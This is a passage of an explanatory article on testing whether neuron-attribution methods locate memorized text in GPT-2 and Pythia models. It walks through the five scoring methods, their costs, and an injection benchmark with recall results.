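# Testing whether localization methods find memorized sequences in language models

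## What does it mean to locate a memorized sequence in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of writing to continue text. It can learn some passages so closely that it reproduces them word for word when a user types the opening. Researchers call this memorization. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, collected such passages from GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). The passages include Churchill quotations, the MIT software license, digits of pi and a journalist's email address. Localization means identifying the parts of the network responsible for reproducing one such passage.

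Much of the interest in locating memorized sequences comes from people who want a passage removed. Web text contains personal details, and European data protection law gives individuals a right to have their data erased, as *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) notes. A developer could delete the details from the training data and train again, but *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls this infeasible given the cost of training current models. The alternative is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces specified information. Some unlearning methods begin by choosing which weights to change, so a wrong location is a serious problem for them.

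Copyright is another reason to locate memorized sequences. In a case that the German collecting society GEMA brought against Suno, whose AI model generates music, the Munich regional court treated memorization inside the model as an act of reproduction. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The Munich court reasoned that the model contains a copy because people can extract the original. That argument doesn't depend on knowing where the copy is stored, but a developer who had to remove the copy would need to know more. Researchers are also interested in the location for its own sake, since it can help show whether these networks store a text in a few places or spread it over many.

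### How a model recites

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To test for memorization, a researcher cuts a training text into a prefix *p*, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix *s*, the true continuation. The probability that the model generates the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

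P(s | p) = ∏ P(sₜ | p, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

The product of many token probabilities can be much lower than any one of them. A model that gives each token of a 48-token suffix a probability of 0.99 would produce the full suffix in only about 62% of random draws.

Greedy decoding avoids the randomness by always choosing the model's most probable next token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Each chosen token is added to the input, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies the true earlier tokens at every step and records only the model's prediction for the next one, so the same mistake affects only one token. A model can therefore score well under teacher forcing and still diverge from the passage when it generates the text on its own.

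### The feed-forward layer as a sum

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W and applies a nonlinear function σ, which gives a hidden vector h = σ(Wx). It then multiplies h by a second matrix V to get the output o, and the layer adds o to the model's running representation of the text.

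Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the second multiplication as a sum over the coordinates of h:

o = Σ hᵢ vᵢ

For localization, a neuron is one coordinate hᵢ together with the output vector vᵢ that it scales. The activation hᵢ is a single number that changes with the input, and vᵢ is a column of V that stays fixed after training. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers.

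Ablating neuron *i* means setting hᵢ to zero, which removes the term hᵢvᵢ from the sum. Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 0.5 and output vectors (1, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 4). The output is (2, 0) + (0, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). Ablating the first neuron changes it to (0, 2). Ablating the second neuron changes nothing on this input because its activation is already zero, even though its output vector is the longest.

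Each term can also be interpreted through its effect on individual tokens. If e_w is the vector that the model uses to score token *w*, then adding hᵢvᵢ multiplies the unnormalized probability of *w* by exp(e_w · hᵢvᵢ), which raises it when the product is positive and lowers it when the product is negative. Geva and colleagues asked annotators to look for themes among the tokens that individual output vectors promote most. In GPT-2, 37% of those tokens belonged to a recognizable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Such a neuron could help the model produce a memorized menu, but it would presumably also help with any other text about drinks.

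Ablating a neuron removes exactly its term from the layer's output, but later layers respond to the changed input, so the final effect can be larger or smaller than the missing term suggests. Setting the activation to zero is also debatable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. A common alternative, mean ablation, substitutes the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider this slightly more principled in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Chang and colleagues used zero and searched only feed-forward neurons, assuming that these matter most for memorized text.

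### When a text counts as memorized

The strictest common definition of memorization requires an exact match. A sequence is *k*-extractable if the model generates it exactly when given the *k* tokens that precede it in the training data. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) reports that most studies set *k* between 30 and 50. Very short prefixes have many reasonable continuations, and very long ones can make the task trivial.

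A single changed comma would fail an exact match, so Chang and colleagues use two measures that allow for near misses. Token accuracy is the share of suffix tokens that the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For example, the square root of 2 begins with the digits 14142135. If a model writes 1414135, the distance is 1 because it dropped a 2, even though the last four digits would all count as wrong if compared position by position. If it writes 1414139, the distance is 2 because the final digit is also wrong.

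Their memorized sequences have a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. Token accuracy on the suffix must be at least 90%, which allows up to four wrong tokens, and the text from greedy decoding must differ from the true suffix by at most 20 characters. The suffix must also contain at least 16 different tokens, which excludes mostly repetitive passages.

A model can reproduce a text without having memorized it, because some continuations are easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens by comparing Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages written after the data's cutoff date. With 10-token suffixes, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the comparison passages, which is the false-positive rate. Predictability could therefore account for about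 a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be contaminated with training text. Chang and colleagues used 48-token suffixes, close to the length at which false positives were rare, but their criterion is looser than an exact match. Their GPT2-XL results carry a further uncertainty because they had no access to the model's training data and had to search for passages that were probably in it.

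A model can also memorize text that it almost never outputs verbatim. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to *The Da Vinci Code* and to a later book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. They now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both more probable than comparable unseen text and reproducible within a realistic number of queries. Wei and colleagues found the same gap in models that they trained on deliberately repeated passages. With Wikipedia text, one 8-billion-parameter model showed memorization after 4 repetitions when measured by the passage's average probability, but only after 16 when tested for exact reproduction.

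After an experiment tries to erase a sequence, the model may stop reciting it but still assign it a much higher probability than text it never saw. The usual tests also present the prefix on its own, as *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) observes, so they don't show what the model would do if it were also given the surrounding document.

An erasure experiment needs a check on collateral damage as well, because a model that can no longer write English will not recite anything. The standard check is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

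perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

A model that gives every true token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, the same as guessing uniformly among 20 tokens. If perplexity on unrelated text rises after an ablation, the ablation has damaged more than its target.

### Storing a sequence, and being necessary or sufficient to recite it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines localization as identifying the components of a model responsible for a certain behavior. For Chang and colleagues, this means identifying a small set of neurons responsible for reciting one sequence. They exclude the input and output token embeddings, which the model needs to generate any text.

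"Responsible" can mean several things, however, and neurons that are responsible in one sense may not be in another. Neurons may store a sequence, meaning that training placed the information specific to that text in their weights. They may be necessary, meaning that the model fails to recite the sequence without them. Or they may be sufficient, meaning that the model still recites it when the experimenter switches off the other neurons under test.

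Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between necessity and sufficiency with logic gates. If an output requires both A and B, removing either one breaks it, and neither is enough alone. If either A or B is enough, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time sees no effect and may conclude that both are irrelevant. Real models contain such backup components, which become active when another component fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

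Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a clear case in Llama-3.1-8B, where six neurons in six layers make the model favor words that begin with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of ablation by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Ablating all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. The divergence was only 0.053 when they instead kept those six, plus four neurons that are active across many kinds of text, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers.

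They then removed members of the group while keeping the other neurons in those layers off. Removing any single member left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Yet keeping only the strongest of the six reduced it from 4.56 to 0.68, so even a neuron with a large effect on its own could be removed with little change if the other five remained. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. These examples involve grammar and copying, and a memorized passage may not have the same structure, but they show why a neuron's individual effect can be a poor guide to its role in a group.

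Storage is harder still to establish. Lasy and colleagues looked for the connections that start a recitation in GPT-Neo-125m. When they replaced the signals on 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, with signals from a different text, the model's accuracy on the memorized token fell from 97% to about 12%. They suggest that a small trigger controls when the model recites, while the stored text is spread more widely through the network. If so, breaking the trigger could stop the recitation but leave the text in place. This remains a hypothesis from one small model, and the 141 connections performed poorly when the researchers used zero ablation instead.

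Hase and colleagues' work on factual knowledge supports a similar warning. They used a method called causal tracing to estimate which layers of the model GPT-J held each of 652 facts, and then edited the weights to make the model give a false answer. The edits' average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Once they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained only another 0.1% of the variation in success. Changing a model's behavior by intervening at some place is thus weak evidence that the information was stored there.

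Chang and colleagues reply that ablation is a more demanding test than editing. Editing can write something new into almost any layer, whereas switching neurons off gives the experimenter little freedom to produce a chosen result. This is a good reply to the concern about overwriting, but it does not address triggers, since ablating a trigger would also stop the recitation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation shows its effect on the prompts tested but does not yet single out one location.

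### Why the answer is hard to check

Ordinary training adjusts weights throughout the network and leaves no record of where a given sequence is stored, so there is no ground truth for testing localization methods. Boglioni and colleagues explain that it is circular to grade these methods against a trusted attribution method, which scores each neuron's importance for a sequence. The grade measures only agreement with the chosen method, and there is no independent reference to show that either is correct. For instance, two methods that both favor neurons with large activations would agree closely even if large activations had nothing to do with where the sequence was stored.

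Researchers can avoid this circularity in two ways, and Chang and colleagues turned both into benchmarks in 2023, using GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. To test for storage, they store a new sentence in weights chosen beforehand and count how many of the corresponding neurons a localization method finds. To test for necessity, they take a sequence that the model learned in ordinary training, ablate the neurons that a method selects, and measure how much of the sequence the model can no longer recite and how much other text it retains.

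## How do the five neuron-scoring methods work?

A localization method gives every feed-forward neuron an attribution score, a number used to rank its importance for reciting one sequence. Chang and colleagues compared five methods, four of which fit the families that Arora, Acharya and colleagues describe in *Matryoshka Attribution* (2026). Zero-Out intervenes on the model by switching off neurons and measuring the effect. Integrated Gradients estimates the effect from gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when one number inside the network changes slightly. Slimming and Hard Concrete train a mask, which has one switch per neuron. The fifth method, Activations, only reads values the model already computes.

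### The memorization loss

Zero-Out, Slimming and Hard Concrete all need a single number for how well the model recites a sequence. Chang and colleagues use the memorization loss, the mean negative log-probability of the suffix tokens:

ℓ(x) = −(1/T) Σ log P(sₜ | p, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Here x is the whole sequence and T is the number of tokens in its suffix. The loss is zero if the model gives every suffix token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities fall. The calculation uses teacher forcing.

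The probability of the whole suffix equals exp(−T·ℓ), so it can be computed from the loss, and vice versa. In the earlier example of 48 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the loss is about 0.010.

### Zero-Out

Zero-Out is the brute-force method. It ablates one neuron, computes the loss again and records the rise:

A(i) = ℓ(x) with neuron i ablated − ℓ(x) with the model intact

It then restores that neuron, ablates the next one and continues until every neuron has a score. A large positive score means the model recites the sequence much worse without the neuron, while a negative score means it does slightly better.

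Because the loss is an average over tokens, different kinds of damage can produce nearly the same score. Suppose every token of a 48-token suffix starts at a probability of 0.99. Ablating one neuron lowers all of them to 0.90, which raises the loss by 0.095. Ablating another lowers only one token, to 0.01, which raises the loss by 0.096. Under greedy decoding, the model would still recite the whole suffix after the first ablation, since a token with a probability of 0.90 is always the most probable one, but it would get the damaged token wrong after the second.

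The approach has a precedent in image recognition. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one part of an image at a time with a grey square and observed how the classifier's output changed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did the same inside language-processing networks in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), setting one hidden unit to zero and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over many examples. Chang and colleagues use the plain difference on one sequence, so their scores describe only that sequence.

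Li and colleagues also found that importance was lower and more evenly spread in the higher layers of a network that labelled parts of speech. They concluded that the final decision in those layers was more robust to a change in any one unit. If recitation is similarly spread across neurons, many neurons that matter as a group will each have a small Zero-Out score.

The doubts about zero as a neutral setting also apply to high scores. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that zeroing a unit may lower performance by putting the network in an unusual state, and that the score alone can't distinguish this effect from the unit's real importance.

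### Activations

Activations scores a neuron by the size of the term hᵢvᵢ that it adds to its layer's output, which is the absolute value of the activation times the length of the output vector. The method averages this over the suffix:

A(i) = (1/T) Σ |hᵢ,ₜ| · ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ,ₜ is the neuron's activation when the model is about to predict suffix token t. The three-neuron layer from the previous section has activations 2, 0 and 0.5 and output vectors (1, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 4), so the scores for a single token are 2, 0 and 2. The first and third neurons rank equally, even though they push the output in different directions.

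The measure comes from Geva and colleagues, who used it to pick the ten most dominant neurons in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. They examined cases where a layer moved the model's eventual choice of token into first place and it stayed there through the remaining layers. In these cases, the dominant neurons added 1.3 on average to that token's score (the logarithm of its unnormalized probability), compared with 0.01 for ten random neurons. A large term is therefore a reasonable sign of influence. But individual contributions ranged from 8.5 down to −4.9, so some dominant neurons substantially lowered the chosen token's score. Activations can't detect this because its formula doesn't take into account which token the model should produce.

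An even simpler version leaves out the vector length. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) used raw activation as the baseline in a study of single facts. Suppressing the neurons this baseline selected reduced the probability of the correct answer by only 1.47% on average. The baseline also tended to select the same neurons for unrelated facts. It chose roughly four neurons per fact, and two facts about different kinds of relation shared an average of 1.92. Activations also accounts for vector length, but it still favors neurons that are active on almost any text.

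### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients began as a way to explain a prediction in terms of its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. A simpler approach multiplies each input by its gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) to show how this simpler approach can fail. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the simpler approach gives x no credit, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

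Memorized text is likely to cause this problem because the model already gives most suffix tokens a probability close to 1. Small changes to an activation then hardly affect the probability, even if removing the neuron would affect it a great deal.

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by choosing a baseline that represents absence, such as a black image. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, average the gradient along the way, and multiply that average by the distance. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½, and ½ × 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full change in output. With many inputs, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the real input and at the baseline.

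However, there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the entire output because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Another method, based on Shapley values, averages over the possible orders of switching on the inputs and gives each input half the credit.

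Dai and colleagues applied the technique to feed-forward neurons instead of inputs. They gave BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and called the highest-scoring neurons knowledge neurons. They found about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%.

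Dai and colleagues scored neurons on several wordings of each fact and kept only those that scored highly on most of them, to discard neurons that respond to grammar or particular words. A passage memorized word for word has no alternative wordings, so Chang and colleagues used the scores on the passage itself.

For each layer and each suffix token, they scale the layer's whole hidden vector h from zero up to its real value and follow the probability of the correct token:

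A(i) = (1/T) Σ hᵢ,ₜ ∫₀¹ ∂Pₜ(αhₜ)/∂hᵢ dα

Pₜ(αhₜ) is the probability of suffix token t when the layer's hidden vector is multiplied by α. At α = 0 the layer's neurons contribute nothing, and at α = 1 the model is intact. Chang and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 evenly spaced values of α (0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1). They follow *knowledge neurons*, an open-source program that replicates the BERT method and extends it to GPT models.

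Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, and advised checking that the scores add up to the expected total. Chang and colleagues tried step counts across the same range and saw no improvement above 20.

Integrated Gradients uses probabilities, whereas Zero-Out uses their logarithms. For a single token, the scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the change in probability between zeroing the layer and leaving it intact, which can't exceed 1. The memorization loss has no upper limit, so a single token whose probability falls sharply can have much more weight in a Zero-Out score.

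The approach is still used to remove private information. In DEPN, a method that finds and edits "privacy neurons", other researchers applied integrated gradients to a BERT model trained on company emails. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) still uses DEPN as a comparison method.

### Slimming

Slimming searches for a group of neurons that works well together by training a mask over all of them at once, whereas Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients score each neuron separately. Each neuron gets a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model uses mᵢhᵢ in place of the neuron's activation hᵢ. A value of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 ablates it, and 0.4 reduces its contribution to 40%.

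Every mask value starts at 1, so training begins with the ordinary model. An optimizer then adjusts the values in small steps to minimize

ℓ(x; m) + λ Σ |mᵢ|

The training objective has two parts. The first is the memorization loss with the mask in place. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute mask values, weighted by a constant λ. The penalty drives a neuron's mask value toward zero if the neuron contributes little to the recitation. After each step, the program clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1. At the end of training, each neuron's mask value is its attribution score.

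The technique comes from pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. In *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) attached a scaling factor to each channel (the output of one filter) of an image classifier. They trained the factors alongside the weights under an L1 penalty, removed the channels whose factors had shrunk, and continued training the remaining network. Several rounds of this procedure made one image classifier 20 times smaller. *EarlyBERT* (2021) describes a similar procedure for transformers, with trainable coefficients on the feed-forward neurons and attention heads.

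Chang and colleagues changed the goal from keeping a pruned classifier good at its whole task to having a masked model recite one sequence. They also froze the model's weights and trained only the mask, which avoids a problem that Liu and colleagues describe. If the weights can change too, training can shrink a scaling factor and enlarge the neighbouring weights to compensate. The network then computes the same thing, so a small factor is not evidence of low importance. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using scaling factors that were already part of the network's normalization layers.

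The mask method searches for neurons that are sufficient for reciting the sequence, whereas Zero-Out tests whether each neuron is necessary. Both methods use only the target sequence. A neuron that the model needs for writing any English can therefore keep a high mask value, because the model can't recite the target without it.

### Hard Concrete

The L1 penalty grows in proportion to each mask value, so training can reduce the total loss by slightly turning down even a useful neuron, and many mask values end up between 0 and 1. Suppose that turning one neuron down to m adds (1 − m)² to the memorization loss, and that the penalty's weight λ is 0.4. The total (1 − m)² + 0.4m is lowest at m = 0.8, so the neuron ends up partly turned down even though the model recites the sequence best at m = 1. This is a problem for localization because the experimenter will later ablate whole neurons, and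 a mask full of intermediate values describes a model that differs from any the experimenter will test.

An L0 penalty adds the same fixed amount to the loss for any value other than zero. With the same numbers, leaving the neuron fully open adds 0.4 and closing it adds 1. Any setting in between adds 0.4 plus some loss from damage to the recitation, so partly closing the neuron is worse than leaving it fully open. A neuron whose complete removal added only 0.1 to the loss would close.

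An L0 penalty is a count, so it has no useful gradient. A computer also couldn't try every combination, since GPT2-XL has 307,200 feed-forward neurons and each could be on or off. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) replaced the fixed switches with random ones and trained their probabilities.

In Chang and colleagues' version, each neuron has a trainable positive number mᵢ. At each training step, the program draws a random number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

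m̂ᵢ = sigmoid( (log(uᵢ/(1 − uᵢ)) + log mᵢ) / β )

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger mᵢ makes values near 1 more likely. The result can come very close to 0 or 1 but never reaches them, so the program stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

m̄ᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2·m̂ᵢ − 0.1))

With mᵢ = 1 and β = 0.5, the setting Louizos and colleagues use as an illustration, a draw of 0.2 gives m̂ᵢ = 0.059, which stretches to −0.03 and clips to exactly 0. A draw of 0.7 gives 0.84, which stretches to 0.91 and which clipping leaves unchanged. A draw of 0.9 gives 0.99, which stretches to 1.09 and clips to exactly 1. Over many draws, about 23% of the final values are exactly 0, 23% are exactly 1, and 54% lie in between.

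The temperature, β, controls how often the switch takes a value between 0 and 1. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts these intermediate values from 54% to about 12%, so the mask behaves more like a set of on/off switches. At a temperature of zero, the switch would be randomly either on or off, and gradient training would no longer work. Even above zero, clipping blocks the gradient from the memorization loss to mᵢ on any step where the draw lands on exactly 0 or 1. Training still makes progress because the average over many draws changes smoothly with mᵢ.

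The penalty can now use the probability that a switch is open at all, which does have a gradient:

R = Σ sigmoid( log mᵢ + β log 11 )

The number 11 is 1.1 divided by 0.1, both of which come from the stretched range. With β = 0.5, a neuron's switch is at least partly open in about 98.5% of draws if log mᵢ = 3 and in about 14% if log mᵢ = −3. Training minimizes the memorization loss plus λR, again with the model's weights frozen. R is the expected number of switches that are at least partly open, so a switch at 0.3 counts as much as one at 1.

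After training, each neuron's attribution score is sigmoid(log mᵢ), with no random draw. Louizos and colleagues also stretch and clip this value when they use the finished network, which sets many switches to exactly 0 or 1. Chang and colleagues omit that step, so their scores remain graded. This suits a ranking because clipping would have left many neurons tied.

Like Slimming, the method was first used to shrink networks. Louizos and colleagues trained the switches together with the weights. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) applied the method to pretrained language models in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, putting switches on individual weights to find smaller networks that could withstand adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause mistakes). Chang and colleagues put the switches on neurons to compare the results fairly with Activations and Integrated Gradients.

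### From scores to a set of neurons

The five methods' scores have different units and ranges, so Chang and colleagues select neurons by rank. They take the top k% of neurons within each layer, using the same k for every layer and method. GPT2-XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so k = 0.1% selects about 6 neurons in each layer and k = 0.5% selects 32. In the deletion tests they skip the bottom layer, so k = 0.1% selects about 300 neurons across the other 47 layers.

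Chang and colleagues also tried ranking all the neurons in the model together, which might seem more natural, particularly in the injection tests, where the researchers choose the target weights at random across all layers. They found that all the methods give larger scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so a single ranking would select almost nothing from the upper ones. Recall was lower overall, although the order of the methods stayed much the same.

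A drawback of the quota is that it selects the same share of neurons from every layer, even layers that have little to do with the sequence. It also fixes the total number in advance, so the procedure will return several hundred neurons even if training a mask shows that 50 are enough for the model to recite a short passage.

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more selective rule. It chooses the layers that matter most for one token of the memorized text, then takes the top five neurons in each, for at most 25 candidates. The token is normally the first in the continuation that isn't a common function word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. Because the rule targets the start of the recitation instead of averaging over the whole suffix, it may miss neurons that matter only for later tokens.

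### Cost and tuning

Chang and colleagues timed each method on one sequence memorized by Pythia-6.9B, using a single RTX A6000 graphics card. Their test set for this model has 500 sequences, so the last column shows each time multiplied by 500.

| Method | Main calculation | One sequence | 500 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | One run of the model | about 0.3 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Slimming | Training a graded mask | about 12 seconds | 1.7 hours |
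| Hard Concrete | Training a nearly binary mask | about 1 minute | 8.3 hours |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 gradients per layer and token | about 43 minutes | 15 days |
| Zero-Out | One ablation per neuron | about 8.5 hours | 177 days |

The running times differ because some methods have to run the model far more often than others. Pythia-6.9B has 524,288 feed-forward neurons (32 layers of 16,384), and Zero-Out needs a separate ablation for each. At about 17 ablations per second, that takes about 8.5 hours for one short passage, so Chang and colleagues have no Zero-Out results for this model.

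Integrated Gradients is faster because one gradient calculation covers all the neurons in a layer, but it repeats that calculation for each of 32 layers, 48 tokens and 20 steps, or 30,720 times in all. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* also gives the amount of computation as a reason such methods are hard to apply to models with millions of neurons. The mask methods avoid most of this computation because each training step adjusts every switch in the model at once.

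These times don't include choosing the settings. Activations has none, and Integrated Gradients needs only a number of steps. Slimming requires choosing the penalty strength λ, the size of the training steps and the length of training. Hard Concrete also requires choosing the temperature and the starting value of mᵢ. Chang and colleagues found both mask methods sensitive to these settings and chose them separately for each model using five held-out sequences. Five is a small sample for choosing settings that apply to 100 sequences in GPT2-XL and 500 in each of the larger Pythia models. A poor result from either method could reflect a bad choice of λ as easily as a weakness of the method.

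The same problem persists in newer work. In 2026, Arora and colleagues used an L1 mask and a hard-concrete mask as baselines, and they describe mask training as unstable and in need of significant manual tuning. They also say that a mask trained with one penalty strength suits one level of sparsity, so comparing neuron sets of several sizes requires training several masks. Their method drops the sparsity penalty and trains for all sizes together.

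## Can the methods find neurons where a sequence was deliberately stored?

In their injection benchmark (INJ), Chang and colleagues train a small random set of neurons until the model can reproduce one new sentence, then count how many of those neurons each localization method finds.

### Storing a sentence in chosen weights

The stored sentence has to be new to the model, because otherwise other weights might already hold it. Chang and colleagues use 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The sentences come from a dataset that Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built in *Entity Cloze By Date* to study what language models can infer about things they have never read about. They searched Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, for entries with a start, announcement or discovery date, and took the earliest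 date as the year of origin. Each definition is the opening of the entry's Wikipedia article. Of the entities dated to 2021, 27% are sports events or similar and 20% are films, shows, games and other media. The dataset leaves out people because it is hard to say in which year a person became a new topic.

The dates make it very unlikely that the models had seen these definitions. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a text collection whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020, and GPT-2 is older still. But some words in a definition can be predictable even when its subject is new. The definition of a 2021 tournament probably reads much like that of the 2019 one, so the model only has to learn the parts it couldn't already guess.

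For each sentence, Chang and colleagues follow the same steps:

1. Load a fresh copy of the pretrained model.
2. Pick 1% or 0.1% of the output vectors vᵢ at random from all the feed-forward layers together.
3. Train only those vectors on the sentence, with every other weight frozen.
4. Stop when the loss falls below 0.05.

Each output vector belongs to exactly one neuron, so the list of trained vectors identifies the neurons a method should find. Four models, two injection sizes and 156 sentences make 1,248 altered models, each with one stored sentence. Chang and colleagues released the injection script and the prepared sentences, so other researchers can repeat the test.

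This is the memorization loss with only the sentence's first token as the prefix. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.95 per token. For a 30-token sentence, the model would produce the remaining 29 tokens exactly in at least 23% of random draws. At most two of those tokens could have a probability below one half, so greedy decoding should reproduce the sentence exactly or very nearly.

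Training changes what the randomly chosen neurons add to their layer's output, but not the matrix W, which determines how strongly each neuron responds to a given input. Training therefore has to store the sentence using these neurons' existing responses.

### Measuring recall

Suppose Γ is the set of neurons whose vectors the researchers trained, and Γ̂ is the set that a localization method names when it takes the top k% in each layer. The score is

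Recall@k% = |Γ ∩ Γ̂| / |Γ|

If the researchers trained 300 neurons and the method's list includes 120 of them, recall is 40%, no matter how many other neurons are on the list. Picking k% of the neurons at random would find k% of the trained ones on average. Chang and colleagues average recall over all the sentences, which also averages over many different random sets of neurons.

For each test, the table gives recall when the method selects the same share of neurons as the researchers trained (0.1% or 1%), followed by recall when it selects five times as many (0.5% or 5%). For comparison, random selection scores 0.1% and 0.5% in every model when the researchers train 0.1% of the neurons, and 1% and 5% when they train 1%. All standard errors are below 1.3 percentage points. Zero-Out has no results for Pythia-6.9B because it was too slow.

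| Share trained | Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Hard Concrete | 56.4 / 93.7 | 47.5 / 68.0 | 48.5 / 86.7 | 46.4 / 82.3 |
| | Slimming | 58.9 / 94.4 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 48.3 / 73.9 | 48.5 / 71.0 |
| | Zero-Out | 54.1 / 90.9 | 14.3 / 31.9 | 16.5 / 26.6 | – |
| | Integrated Gradients | 53.5 / 84.8 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 18.0 / 30.2 | 29.3 / 39.6 |
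| | Activations | 11.1 / 51.5 | 7.5 / 30.6 | 21.6 / 52.5 | 34.0 / 59.5 |
| 1% | Hard Concrete | 49.5 / 87.4 | 29.7 / 48.1 | 34.3 / 72.1 | 36.8 / 76.4 |
| | Slimming | 48.1 / 80.7 | 19.3 / 41.1 | 37.0 / 61.5 | 39.9 / 66.5 |
| | Zero-Out | 24.9 / 53.8 | 4.1 / 13.7 | 10.6 / 21.4 | – |
| | Integrated Gradients | 20.5 / 49.9 | 4.3 / 13.3 | 11.6 / 23.9 | 12.8 / 27.2 |
| | Activations | 3.0 / 13.3 | 2.1 / 12.0 | 7.8 / 30.5 | 7.9 / 27.3 |

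Hard Concrete and Slimming, the two methods that train a mask over all neurons at once, find more of the trained neurons than the other methods in every test. Their lead is small when the researchers train 0.1% of GPT-2's neurons and large in almost every other test. In GPT2-XL, for example, Hard Concrete's shorter list contains 47.5% of the trained neurons, while the shorter lists from Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients each contain about 14%.

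The number of neurons storing the sentence may explain part of this. Training 0.1% of GPT-2's neurons means training only 37, so each contributes a lot. Training 1% means training 369, and Zero-Out's recall drops from 54.1% to 24.9% even though it selects ten times as many neurons. When each neuron contributes less, a method that tests neurons one at a time has a smaller effect to detect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients does better in Pythia-6.9B, with 524 trained neurons, than in GPT2-XL, with 307.

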